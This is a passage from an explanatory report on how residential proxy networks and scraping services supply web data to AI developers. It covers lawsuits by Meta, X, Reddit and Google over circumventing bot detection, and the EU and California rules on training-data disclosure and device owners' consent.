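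### Proxy access, scraping services and datasets

What an AI developer can learn about the devices depends on what it buys. If it buys proxy access, it rents only the connections and runs its own crawler, choosing which pages to collect, how fast, and from which country. It can also find out which IP addresses it is using by sending requests to its own website, as Mi and colleagues did for *Resident Evil*. The developer could then look up each address's internet provider and check whether researchers had linked the address to a botnet.

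An IP address does not show whether the device is a phone or a television, or whether its owner accepted a consent screen. To find out, an AI developer has to ask the proxy company which SDKs and app publishers supplied the devices, though a reseller may not know.

A developer that buys a scraping service submits a list of pages, or a description of what it wants, and gets back the contents. The service chooses the connections, and can try a home IP address when a site blocks requests from a data centre. The developer doesn't have to see the addresses used. For example, Olostep's customers could receive a page that Mellowtel's library had fetched in the browser of someone who had installed an unrelated extension.

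A finished dataset is the product furthest removed from the devices. Someone else has already collected the pages, perhaps months earlier and by several routes. A buyer of Bright Data's LinkedIn profiles, for example, cannot tell from them which households' connections carried the requests. If a device owner later opts out, the data collected through that device stays in the dataset. A buyer can still ask the seller for records of how it collected the data, but has to ask before paying, while the seller has a reason to cooperate.

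These purchases overlap. Daniel described one of Alarum's largest orders as a combination of a scraper and a dataset. He also said that outside partners did part of the work for the two largest customers in the early stages. Alarum's policy was to use a partner until it was sure of the demand, then build the product itself or consider buying the partner's. A developer that had carefully checked NetNut's network could therefore still have received data that another company had collected through other devices.

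Most large AI customers split their orders between two or three suppliers, according to Daniel, and each supplier may have its own partners. Alarum's sales of datasets and scrapers grew much faster in 2025 than its sales of plain proxy access, so AI demand was moving towards the products that reveal least about the devices. Convenience is enough to explain this shift, and there is no evidence that developers chose these products to avoid knowing about the devices.

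### What other sellers and AI developers have said

Other sellers make similar claims with less detail. Accounts of AI customers at Bright Data, Grass and Mellowtel do not name any developer. Krebs on Security reports that many of the largest proxy companies have rewritten their public material to emphasise AI training. This shows that they want AI companies as customers, but does not show who their customers are.

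Major technology companies have acknowledged scraping the web on a large scale, and Krebs on Security counts more than 70 copyright lawsuits against them. This acknowledgment does not show that they used home connections, because a company can scrape billions of pages from its own servers under its own name, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with GPTBot and ClaudeBot.

Perplexity has disclosed more than most AI companies, confirming that it occasionally uses BrowserBase, an outside service that opens web pages in cloud browsers. This does not show that it uses residential proxies.

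### Why experts link the growth of proxies to AI

Riley Kilmer of Spur argues that AI turned web data into a commodity everybody wanted, and that its owners responded by restricting access or charging for it. In KrebsOnSecurity (2025), she says operators of scrapers that gather text for language models turn to residential proxies when a site forces visitors to use an app or log in, or when the data costs more than they can pay.

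Daniel described the same process when an analyst asked him in March 2026 how Alarum was keeping up with websites' defences. He said that collection was becoming harder, and that this was "an opportunity and not a threat" because it kept smaller competitors out. Kilmer sells tools for detecting proxies and Daniel sold access to them, so their agreement is good evidence that demand for proxies rises when websites block collection.

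Daniel and Kilmer disagree about what kind of data is involved. Daniel said Alarum collected only publicly available data, and that websites' security tools sometimes mistook the collection for a cyberattack. Kilmer's examples include content behind a login page, which few people would call public. A home IP address alone does not get a scraper past a login, so its operator would also need an account.

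Some experts make a much stronger claim, reported by Krebs on Security, that an unofficial Android television box is "almost certainly" using a significant amount of bandwidth each month to help train AI models. A box that serves many customers for months has probably carried some requests for AI companies, but nobody has measured whether the amount is significant. The same article also links Popa to advertising fraud and account takeovers.

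### Other explanations for the growth

The supply of home IP addresses can grow even if demand does not. Botnet operators such as Aisuru's add hijacked devices because they can earn money by renting them out or installing proxy SDKs on them. Benjamin Brundage of Synthient told KrebsOnSecurity that IPIDEA aggressively offered other proxy companies low prices on bandwidth to resell. Such cheap supply would attract fraudsters and price-comparison companies as well as scrapers collecting data for AI.

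Some of the apparent growth may come from how researchers count. In October 2025, Kilmer said Spur had seen 250 million residential proxy addresses in 90 days. Because home IP addresses change, the number of devices was far smaller. Resale can also put the same address in several companies' networks, making each look larger.

Bright Data and Oxylabs disputed the growth figures that KrebsOnSecurity put to them. Oxylabs said its network had grown recently, but far more slowly than Spur's figures suggested. Rony Shalit, Bright Data's chief compliance and ethics officer, said the company had seen no tenfold or hundredfold expansion and suspected that someone was passing off other addresses as Bright Data's. The companies were at least partly right, since KrebsOnSecurity later corrected figures that had mixed the addresses of home devices with other addresses.

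AI scraping could surge even if the number of devices stayed the same, because existing devices can carry more data. Alarum's monthly volume rose about twentyfold in a year. AI is probably a major reason proxy networks carry more traffic than they used to. The evidence that it has brought more homes into these networks is weaker, because botnet operators and resellers had their own reasons to add devices.

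### Why the data cannot be traced to a household

No public record traces any AI model's training data to a particular household. The proxy company can link a customer's account to the home that carried each request, if it keeps the records. The account may belong to a reseller, in which case only the reseller knows who the customer is. To trace the data, someone would also have to match those records with the seller's deliveries and the developer's list of pages used in training. All of these records are private, and the FBI's seizure of NetNut's domains in July 2026 has not made any of them public.

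The invented facts that Seiden and colleagues used to test chatbots could help show which AI companies use pages fetched through home connections. A researcher could give each visiting IP address a different set of facts, so that a chatbot's answer would reveal which address had fetched the page. This would work better for pages that a chatbot looks up while answering than for training data, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a fact that appeared only once in its training data. It would not show whether the chatbot's developer had paid for the home connection or had bought the page from a company that did.

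## Lawsuits by Meta, X, Reddit and Google

Websites rarely find out who bought the data that scrapers took from them, but they sometimes know which company sells it. Since 2023, Meta, X, Reddit and Google have sued companies that scrape their pages or supply the means to do so. Most of the rulings so far decide only whether a claim may go forward. At that stage the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so a website can win such a ruling without proving them.

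### Meta and X against Bright Data

Meta sued Bright Data for scraping Facebook and Instagram, alleging that this broke their terms. In January 2024, a federal court in California ruled that the terms did not bar scraping public pages while logged out, because they covered what people did as users of the two services and Bright Data needed no account to read those pages. Meta dropped the rest of the case the following month. The ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, so it did not settle whether broader terms could bind logged-out visitors.

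X sued Bright Data in July 2023 for evading X's limits on visitors, selling the data it collected, and selling software and proxy access that let customers do the same. Judge William Alsup, of the same court, dismissed the suit in May 2024. According to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*, he found that X had not alleged any damage from Bright Data's access to the site. He rejected the claims about copying because they conflicted with federal copyright law.

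X does not own its users' posts. Users give it a non-exclusive licence, which lets X publish their posts but not stop others from copying them. X tried to stop the copying through its terms of service. Alsup (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, restated his objections to this in November. He wrote that X was interfering with its users' right to decide who may copy their posts, and with copying that the law permits as fair use. He added that X was happy to let others copy the posts "so long as it gets paid". He also objected that X was restricting the use of plain facts, such as who follows whom, which copyright does not protect.

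Alsup compared X to a historian who fills a book with other people's quotations and facts. If a second historian copies only those quotations and facts, the first may feel cheated but has no claim for the copying. The first might still have a claim if the second gained access to the book unlawfully, and X's case now depends on this distinction between copying and unlawful access.

Other judges may not follow Alsup on copying. The Copyright Act expressly displaces state-law claims equivalent to copyright, and Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) explains that appeals courts disagree about whether a breach-of-contract claim counts as equivalent. Alsup instead asked whether enforcing X's terms would undermine the purposes of copyright law. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, welcomes this approach but describes the case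 as one of very few to use it for a dispute of this kind.

### X's second attempt

In November 2024, Alsup allowed X to revive its claims about access because it had now described the damage. X said that scrapers made up only 3 to 5 percent of its traffic but as much as 99 percent of requests to some parts of the site. It also said that scrapers requested material ordinary users seldom wanted, which took more resources to retrieve. According to X, this caused occasional server failures and forced it to spend more than $100 million a year on extra capacity. Those allegations were enough for a claim of trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property in a way that damages it or deprives the owner of its use.

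The order also bears on residential proxies. X limits how much each visitor can read and identifies visitors partly by IP address. It alleged that Bright Data got around those limits by using millions of changing addresses and switching to another when X blocked one. Bright Data argued that rotating addresses was not deceptive. Alsup thought it plausibly was, even for pages that need no login, because X would have restricted the visitor if it had known the requests came from the same source. He added that the evidence might not ultimately support the theory.

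Bright Data also argued that X had not shown any scraping of pages that require a login. Alsup disagreed, because X had named material that only logged-in users could see and that scrapers requested far more often than people did.

X added claims under two computer-crime laws and under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the provision that Reddit and Google later relied on. Bright Data wanted to challenge these claims separately, but Alsup told it to let the exchange of evidence go ahead first. He allowed X to pursue Bright Data over how it accessed the site, but again refused to revive the claims over copying. He did not rule on whether any of X's allegations were true.

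### What section 1201 prohibits

Section 1201 makes it illegal to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to supply tools for doing so. Congress wrote it with DVD and software piracy in mind, but companies have since tried to use it against makers of printer ink refills and garage door openers, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Damages range from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

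A Section 1201 claim suits platforms that publish other people's writing. Section 1201 is itself federal copyright law, so a scraper can't defeat the claim with the argument that Alsup used against X's terms. The law also lets "any person injured" sue, so the plaintiff may not have to own the copyright. The platform still has to show that its bot detection controls access to a copyrighted work with the copyright owner's authority.

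### The chain Reddit alleges

Reddit sued SerpApi, Oxylabs, AWMProxy and Perplexity in New York on 22 October 2025. Reddit wants money and a court order to stop the scraping, according to Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025). SerpApi is a Texas company that sells Google's search results in bulk. Oxylabs is a Lithuanian proxy company, and Spur found its subsidiary's SDK in television apps. Reddit describes AWMProxy as a former Russian botnet.

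In the suit, Reddit accuses these companies of scraping its posts from Google's search results, not from Reddit's own site. Reddit licenses its posts to Google, which shows excerpts in search results and protects those results with SearchGuard, a system that tests whether a visitor is a person. Reddit alleges that SerpApi disguised its automated searches as human ones to get past SearchGuard, and that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to collect the excerpts and build its answers from them. Reddit has also licensed its content to OpenAI, and says Perplexity had less reason to pay for a licence because it could get the posts this way.

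Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that the three scraping companies collected almost three billion pages of search results in two weeks. That is about 2,500 pages a second. The figure is a combined total and does not show how much each company collected or how much reached Perplexity.

Reddit says it published a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl. According to the lawsuit, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing 'Data Scraper' Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025), Perplexity's answers included the post's contents within hours. If the post really was inaccessible elsewhere, this is strong evidence that Perplexity's material came from Google's results, but it does not show which company fetched them or whether the requests went through home internet connections.

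### How the defendants answered Reddit

Perplexity argued in its motion to dismiss that Reddit had not accused it of breaking any law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). It said that merely buying scraped data is not circumvention, and that section 1201 does not make one company liable for another's circumvention. It also objected to the number of steps between itself and the alleged wrongdoing.

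SerpApi challenged Reddit's right to sue. Under Reddit's user agreement, users own what they write and Reddit has only a non-exclusive licence (PPC Land, *SerpApi pushes to kill Reddit's DMCA suit over Google scraping*). X had lost its copying claims on similar facts. SerpApi also argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to pages that it lets human visitors open freely.

When the suit began, Oxylabs said that no company should claim to own public data that does not belong to it. Oxylabs and AWMProxy were not part of the motions that the court decided in July 2026.

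### What the New York court decided

MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on 31 July that Judge Paul Engelmayer had let most of Reddit's DMCA claims proceed. He held that section 1201 protects others besides copyright owners. Reddit also had some copyrights at stake, because it had written tens of thousands of posts and comments itself.

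According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge also took seriously a harm to Reddit's users. He thought people were more willing to write openly about subjects such as addiction or fertility because they could delete their posts later. Deleting a post from Reddit may achieve little if a scraper has already copied it.

Engelmayer's ruling on Perplexity matters most to AI developers. He found it plausible that Perplexity had circumvented SearchGuard itself, because it allegedly set the parameters and ran the searches through SerpApi's tool. On this reasoning, using another company's scraper does not protect the customer that directs it. A developer that bought a finished dataset would be less directly involved, since it would not have sent any searches, and Engelmayer did not decide whether it would be liable.

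Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's claim under a separate part of section 1201, which covers tools for defeating limits on copying, because SearchGuard keeps bots away from a page but doesn't stop a visitor who has opened the page from copying it. He also dismissed claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment because copyright law displaced them, but kept a claim that SerpApi and Perplexity had conspired to get around SearchGuard. The case against both companies continues, and Reddit still has to prove its allegations.

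### Google's suit against SerpApi

Reddit's suit concerned Google's search pages, but Google was not a party to it. Google sued SerpApi under section 1201 in California on 19 December 2025. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) explains that when a search arrives from an unfamiliar source, SearchGuard sends a small program that the visitor's browser has to run. The browser then returns information about itself. Ordinary browsers do this without the user noticing, but most automated systems fail.

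Google alleges that SerpApi solves a challenge once and shares the resulting pass with many other machines. SerpApi's founder had described using "a multitude of IP addresses that Google sees as normal users". This description fits a residential proxy network, but it does not show whose addresses they were.

Novaknown reports that Google estimates SerpApi runs hundreds of millions of searches a day. That is hard to reconcile with the company's staff of about 42 and reported revenue of a few million dollars a year. At SerpApi's starting price of about $9 per thousand searches, even 100 million paid searches a day would bring in more than $320 million a year. Large discounts or repeated attempts at the same search could explain some of the gap, but either Google's estimate or the revenue figure may be badly wrong. SerpApi calculates that minimum damages based on Google's count would be $7.06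 trillion, which implies about 35 billion violations.

SerpApi is open about what it sells, and says it provides only what anyone can see in a browser. It also says Google wants to limit competition from AI companies and other web services. SerpApi's customers have included Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity. Google offers them few alternatives, since its own paid search service for developers allows at most 10,000 queries a day, no longer accepts new customers and closes on 1 January 2027. This supports SerpApi's point about competition, although a lack of alternatives does not by itself make circumvention legal.

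Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all of Google's claims on 20 July 2026. Google had said that its results were "often" accompanied by an information box that "may contain some copyrighted content". The judge concluded that many results pages contained no copyrighted content, so section 1201 does not apply to them, and Google cannot bring claims over those pages again. She dismissed the claims over boxes that did contain a copyrighted picture because Google had not shown that the picture's owner had authorised SearchGuard, but she allowed Google to revise and refile those claims.

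Google filed a new complaint on 10 August that relied on its licence from Reddit, agreements with two unnamed companies, and its own privacy policy. SerpApi replied in *Google Tried Again. We're Moving to Dismiss Their Claims a Second Time* that Google had quoted nothing about bots or SearchGuard from any of these four documents. It added that the only specific works Google identified were photographs of the baseball players Babe Ruth (1921) and Willie Mays (1951), and that copyright protected neither photograph.

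Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the new complaint on 9 November. Novaknown reports that she found none of the four sources of permission sufficient. She gave Google until 30 November to try a third time. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the case would end permanently if Google missed the deadline. Schwartz adds that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

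Meredith Rose of Public Knowledge, a technology policy non-profit, told Ars Technica that Google had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner". To satisfy the court, Google has to argue that its results pages are full of other people's copyrighted work. Publishers who object to how Google uses their work could then cite that argument against it.

### Two rulings on the same bot detection

Both courts considered SearchGuard, and SerpApi is a defendant in both cases. The judges agreed about more than the results suggest:

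| Question | Google's case, California | Reddit's case, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company sue if it does not own the copyright? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the plaintiff adequately allege circumvention? | Yes | Yes |
| Does SearchGuard protect a copyrighted work? | Not on pages without copyrighted content | Plausibly, in excerpts from Reddit posts |
| Did the copyright owners authorise SearchGuard? | Google has not shown it | Plausibly |

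Engelmayer rejected SerpApi's argument that a measure cannot control access if it lets any human visitor through. He compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other people. The comparison is imperfect, because SearchGuard admits any human visitor and blocks only automated ones, but his conclusion does not depend on it. The test under Section 1201 is whether a visitor must supply information or go through some process to gain access, and a browser must complete SearchGuard's challenge to get Google's results.

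The judges differed over copyrighted works partly because Google and Reddit described the same pages differently. Google described ordinary results as links and text gathered from public sources, which made it hard to claim that SearchGuard protected anyone's copyright. Reddit pointed to specific excerpts several sentences long. SerpApi argued that excerpts were too short for copyright to protect, but Engelmayer replied that the rule against protecting short text covers names, titles and slogans, which are usually no longer than four words.

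The judges' disagreement about authority is harder to explain, because both considered Reddit's licence to Google. When Engelmayer ruled in July, he could distinguish the California case because Google had said only that it had licences, without giving their terms. Google then added some of the terms. Under its agreement with Reddit, worth a reported $60 million a year, Google must not let third parties extract the content and sell it independently. Gonzalez Rogers still did not accept that the people who owned the posts had authorised SearchGuard.

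One possible reason is that permission depends on two agreements, one between the user and Reddit and another between Reddit and Google. Reddit could describe both, and Engelmayer relied on both. He also required only a broad permission to control access, which didn't have to mention SearchGuard. If other courts adopt his view, most large platforms could probably meet the requirement through their user agreements. Under Gonzalez Rogers's stricter approach, they would need clearer evidence of what the owners had agreed to.

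Neither ruling binds the other judge, and appeals would go to different courts. Appeals courts also disagree about whether circumvention is illegal when it has no connection to copyright infringement. Engelmayer avoided that question by finding a sufficient connection in Reddit's case. A rule requiring such a connection would help customers who only want facts from a page, such as prices or search rankings.

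A newspaper suing over articles it wrote itself would have a simpler case than either company, since it owns the copyright and can authorise its own bot detection. But it would have to know whom to sue. ARIJ, the journalism non-profit, has never found out who was behind the scraping of its site.

### Why robots.txt does not count

A robots.txt file gives a publisher much less legal protection than SearchGuard gives Reddit. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and other sites, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. It also claimed under section 1201 that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, had copied its articles despite instructions in the sites' robots.txt files to stay out. Judge Sidney Stein, who sits in the same New York court as Engelmayer, dismissed the section 1201 claim on 15 December 2025 (Stein, 2025, *Opinion & Order*).

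Stein compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to the lawn. A crawler can open the page without supplying anything or completing any process. He also held that even if the file did control access, ignoring it would not be circumvention, because the crawler does not disable or break anything. The motion did not cover Ziff Davis's main infringement claims, so publishers can still sue over the copying itself.

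Stein allowed for exceptions in unusual cases. In 2007, a court in Pennsylvania treated a robots.txt file as an access control because it prevented people from viewing old copies of a website in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The archive's software had been set to obey the file, so visitors couldn't see the copies even if they ignored it.

His ruling is consistent with Engelmayer's. A website may have a claim under section 1201 if it makes every visitor pass a test, but not if it only posts a request that bots leave. This favors sites that can afford bot detection. Section 1201 doesn't protect a small library that keeps its pages open and relies on crawlers to follow its requests if a scraper ignores them.

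Limits based on IP addresses, which residential proxies are designed to get past, fall somewhere between the two because they block visitors without giving them a test. Novaknown reports that Gonzalez Rogers counted changing addresses as part of the circumvention Google alleged, but she considered it together with fake browsers and solved challenges. X's case against Bright Data could give a clearer answer because part of it concerns IP-based limits.

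### What a device owner would have to prove

All four plaintiffs run websites. If they win, they could collect damages or stop some of the scraping, but the people whose phones and televisions relayed the requests would receive nothing. Those households could not easily bring the same claims themselves. Section 1201 protects access to copyrighted works, and a household that relays a request for someone else's web page usually hasn't lost control over a work of its own.

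Trespass to chattels is a closer fit, because a television, like a server, is property. But Alsup's order shows that under California law a plaintiff must allege that the interference damaged the property, reduced its value or deprived the owner of its use for a substantial time. X could point to failing servers and a bill of more than $100 million a year. A television that relays Bright Data's stated average of 50 MB a day probably still works normally, and the broadband bill may not change. Many households could combine their claims, but that would not help if none could show damage.

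The owner of a television box used in a Kimwolf attack would have a stronger argument, since an attack could use up a home's entire upload capacity. The defendant would then be whoever ran the botnet, who might have no money to pay. A proxy company that bought capacity from the botnet would be easier to collect from, but the owner would first have to prove that the company's traffic passed through the box.

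Consent would also have to be absent or invalid. Bright Data could point to its consent screen, and a court might have to decide whether a lodger who pressed "Remove Ads" could consent for the television's owner. Owners of Popa boxes could rely on Synthient's finding that none of the publishers it examined asked for consent. With XCPE, the malware erased its records of what the user had agreed to, so an owner might have to prove the lack of consent without them.

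## Rules and responsibilities for AI developers who buy scraped data

An AI developer that buys scraped data has its own legal duties, regardless of what happens to the company that scraped it. The European Union's are the most detailed. Its AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of its training content. California also requires a summary. These duties mainly protect authors and website owners, and barely address whose devices carried the data.

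### What the EU's code of practice requires

Developers can show that they have an adequate copyright policy by following a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. The code builds on a 2019 directive. For text and data mining, the analysis of large collections by computer, the directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access, unless the copyright owner has opted out in an appropriate way, such as with a machine-readable notice.

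Developers who sign the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. They also agree to honour other widely adopted opt-outs, including those attached to a single file. A robots.txt file can have more legal effect in Europe than it did in Ziff Davis's case in New York, because it may record the owner's refusal, and a valid refusal ends the permission to copy.

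Signatories also promise not to bypass effective technical protection, in particular paywalls and subscriptions. They agree to avoid websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale, to publish details of their crawlers, and to handle complaints from copyright owners.

The chapter does not mention residential proxies. A crawler that followed robots.txt and stayed away from paywalls could send every request through other people's televisions without breaking an explicit commitment. It is less clear whether a signatory may switch between home IP addresses to get around a website's limit on pages per visitor. EU law protects a technical measure only if it controls the use of a work through an access control or similar process. A login clearly does this, and a test for bots may well do so, but it is harder to say whether a limit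 on pages per address does.

The commitments also cover only crawling for text and data mining and for training models. AI companies could argue that they don't apply when a chatbot fetches a page to answer one user's question, much as Perplexity argued about robots.txt.

### Hired crawlers and ready-made datasets

The commitments cover developers' own crawlers and those that others use "on their behalf", so a developer that gives a scraping company a list of websites to copy should make sure the company follows robots.txt.

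The code treats ready-made datasets differently. Its second draft asked developers to do copyright checks on datasets they obtained from others, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The third draft, in March 2025, asked only for reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers used to build a dataset had followed robots.txt. The think tank Open Future objected in *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025) that the draft had reduced a general duty to a set of commitments mostly about web crawling. The final version contains neither check, only a reminder that EU copyright law still applies to content that third parties scraped.

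A developer makes its own copies when it trains on a dataset, so it needs its own legal basis for copying. A publisher's opt-out still applies if a middleman ignored it, but the code gives signatories no procedure for checking whether a middleman has ignored an opt-out.

Some purchases are hard to classify, such as Alarum's combined sale of a scraper and a dataset. The crawling looks like work on the customer's behalf if the customer chose the websites, but not if Alarum had already collected the pages and offered them to everyone.

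### Who has signed, and how enforcement stands

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had called the code too restrictive, did not sign any of it. Perplexity is not on the Commission's list either. TechInformed reported that the early list included no Chinese companies.

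Signing the code does not prove that a developer complies with copyright law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it simplifies supervision because the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Developers who have not signed still need a copyright policy and must show in some other way that it is adequate.

The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models, order corrections and, in serious cases, ask a developer to withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025, and the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions.

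The AI Office moved quickly to formal requests, sending its first on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine.

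In October, the detailed procedure for fines was still a draft. Under that draft, each of six investigative steps could restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. Developers may therefore have to answer for a dataset long after they bought it, so they have good reason to keep records of where it came from.

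### What the training summary reveals

Unlike the code, the training summary is compulsory. Developers have to use a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which asks for different amounts of detail depending on how they obtained the data:

| How the developer obtained the data | What the summary has to include |
|---|---|
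| Its own crawler, or one that someone ran on its behalf | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, dates, types of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| A large public dataset | Its name and a link |
| A dataset that copyright owners licensed | That such licences exist, and the types of media |
| Another private dataset | Its name if publicly known; otherwise a general description of the content |
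| Pages fetched while answering a user, if the model does not learn from them | Nothing |

A developer that hires a scraper to copy a set of news sites has to name the crawler and list the leading domains. If it buys the same articles as a private dataset that the public doesn't know about, it can describe them as copyrighted text in certain languages, without naming the seller or the sites. The Commission allowed this to protect trade secrets, but as a result, developers reveal the least when they buy the product furthest removed from the consumer devices used to collect the data.

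One question on the form covers how developers respected opt-outs, including, where applicable, those their dataset suppliers honoured. A developer has to contact its suppliers to answer this properly. The form has no equivalent question about residential proxies or device owners' consent.

The owner of a small website might learn little even from a complete summary. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, points out that developers have to list only the most relevant domains. A site with hundreds of long articles could still appear on a large developer's list, because many domains contain very little. But a small or medium-sized developer has to list only its top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer enquiries from the owners of unlisted sites.

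Published summaries have fallen short of what the form requires. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, and some, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers. The researchers often struggled to find the summaries, and they graded most of them C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. The grades reflect AIAL's own reading of the law, but it is easy to check whether a summary lists domains.

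The AI Office can order a developer to correct its summary, but it will not check whether the developer used a particular work. People who work with AI developers can report violations through a secure channel the office has set up, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee could use the channel to report that a summary misdescribed a supplier's data, but might have no violation of the AI Act to report if they knew only that the data had passed through infected television boxes.

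### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available in the state to post a summary of their training datasets that covers twelve topics. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists several of them, including the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed any datasets, which is useful for tracing suppliers. None of the twelve topics covers how scrapers accessed web pages, such as through residential proxies.

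xAI has challenged the law, partly on free-speech grounds. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed. In CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), an advocacy group that supports the law says xAI also treats information about material it obtained from others as a trade secret. If the appeals court accepted that argument, the names of data suppliers could stay private too.

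The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, argues for disclosure in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It told the appeals court that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their AI systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed choices. Orr (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosing what a dataset contains won't make companies accountable while their practices and reasons stay hidden. For example, an accurate list of every page in a dataset would not show whether a scraper used residential proxies to obtain them.

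### What European privacy law offers device owners

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects device owners by requiring companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, which can include a home IP address. If a company relies on consent, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it.

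Bright Data's model meets some of these conditions better than others. People who decline can keep using the app, which suggests that their choice is free. But a regulator could reasonably find that leaving is harder than joining, and that a button marked "Remove Ads" does not make clear what the viewer is agreeing to. Popa's publishers are a simpler case because Synthient found none that asked for consent.

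The ePrivacy Directive, the source of Europe's cookie banners, requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary to provide a service the user requested. The rule doesn't mention relaying traffic because it protects information on the device rather than bandwidth. But it may still apply to proxy SDKs, which must store settings to work. Bright Data's SDK also reports details such as the device's battery level.

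The exception distinguishes between proxy apps much as Google Play's policy does. Someone who installs Grass has asked for a service that shares bandwidth, so the app may need no further consent for the storage this requires. The same reasoning doesn't cover a puzzle game, because someone who opens one hasn't asked to share bandwidth.

Under the directive, either the subscriber or the user can give consent. A lodger using a television on someone else's broadband might therefore be able to consent, and it is unclear what happens if the subscriber objects.

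These duties fall mainly on the proxy company and the app maker, which put the software on the device. The AI developer has GDPR duties towards people named in the pages it trains on, such as the owner of a scraped LinkedIn profile. It has no similar duty to the household whose device relayed the page, because it does not normally handle any personal data about that household.

EU data laws may soon change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data and reduce the number of cookie banners, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). A looser cookie rule could also make it easier to install proxy software, depending on the exceptions lawmakers choose.

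### US consumer law and internet providers' terms

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead has "a broad mandate" against unfair or deceptive practices, according to its testimony to the Senate (FTC, 2026). A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC could argue that the word "occasionally" in a disclosure misleads viewers if their television relays traffic every day.

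Under the FTC's law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere do not outweigh. The FTC can count a small harm to many people as substantial. This would help with residential proxies, because a household suing alone over interference with its television would struggle to prove any damage. Owners of Popa boxes also could not avoid being enrolled, because nobody asked them. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC's law, but many states have similar laws that let them.

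The FTC could investigate a proxy company more easily than an AI developer that had no contact with device owners. In 2021, the agency made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with users' photos, but Everalbum had misled those users about their photos. Someone whose television relayed a news article can complain about how the television was used, but has no similar complaint about the article.

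Internet providers' contracts often forbid customers to resell or share their connection, which gives households another reason for caution. A provider could warn or disconnect a customer who accepts a proxy offer, and might do the same to a customer with an infected device who never agreed to take part. The provider has no such contract with the AI developer. To sue the proxy company, the provider would usually have to show that the company knew about the contract terms and intended customers to break them.

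### Whether regulators have acted

The published accounts of the Bright Data, IPIDEA, NetNut and XCPE cases describe no action by the FTC, a state attorney general or a European data protection authority over what device owners agreed to. Regulators often investigate in private, so an enquiry may be under way.

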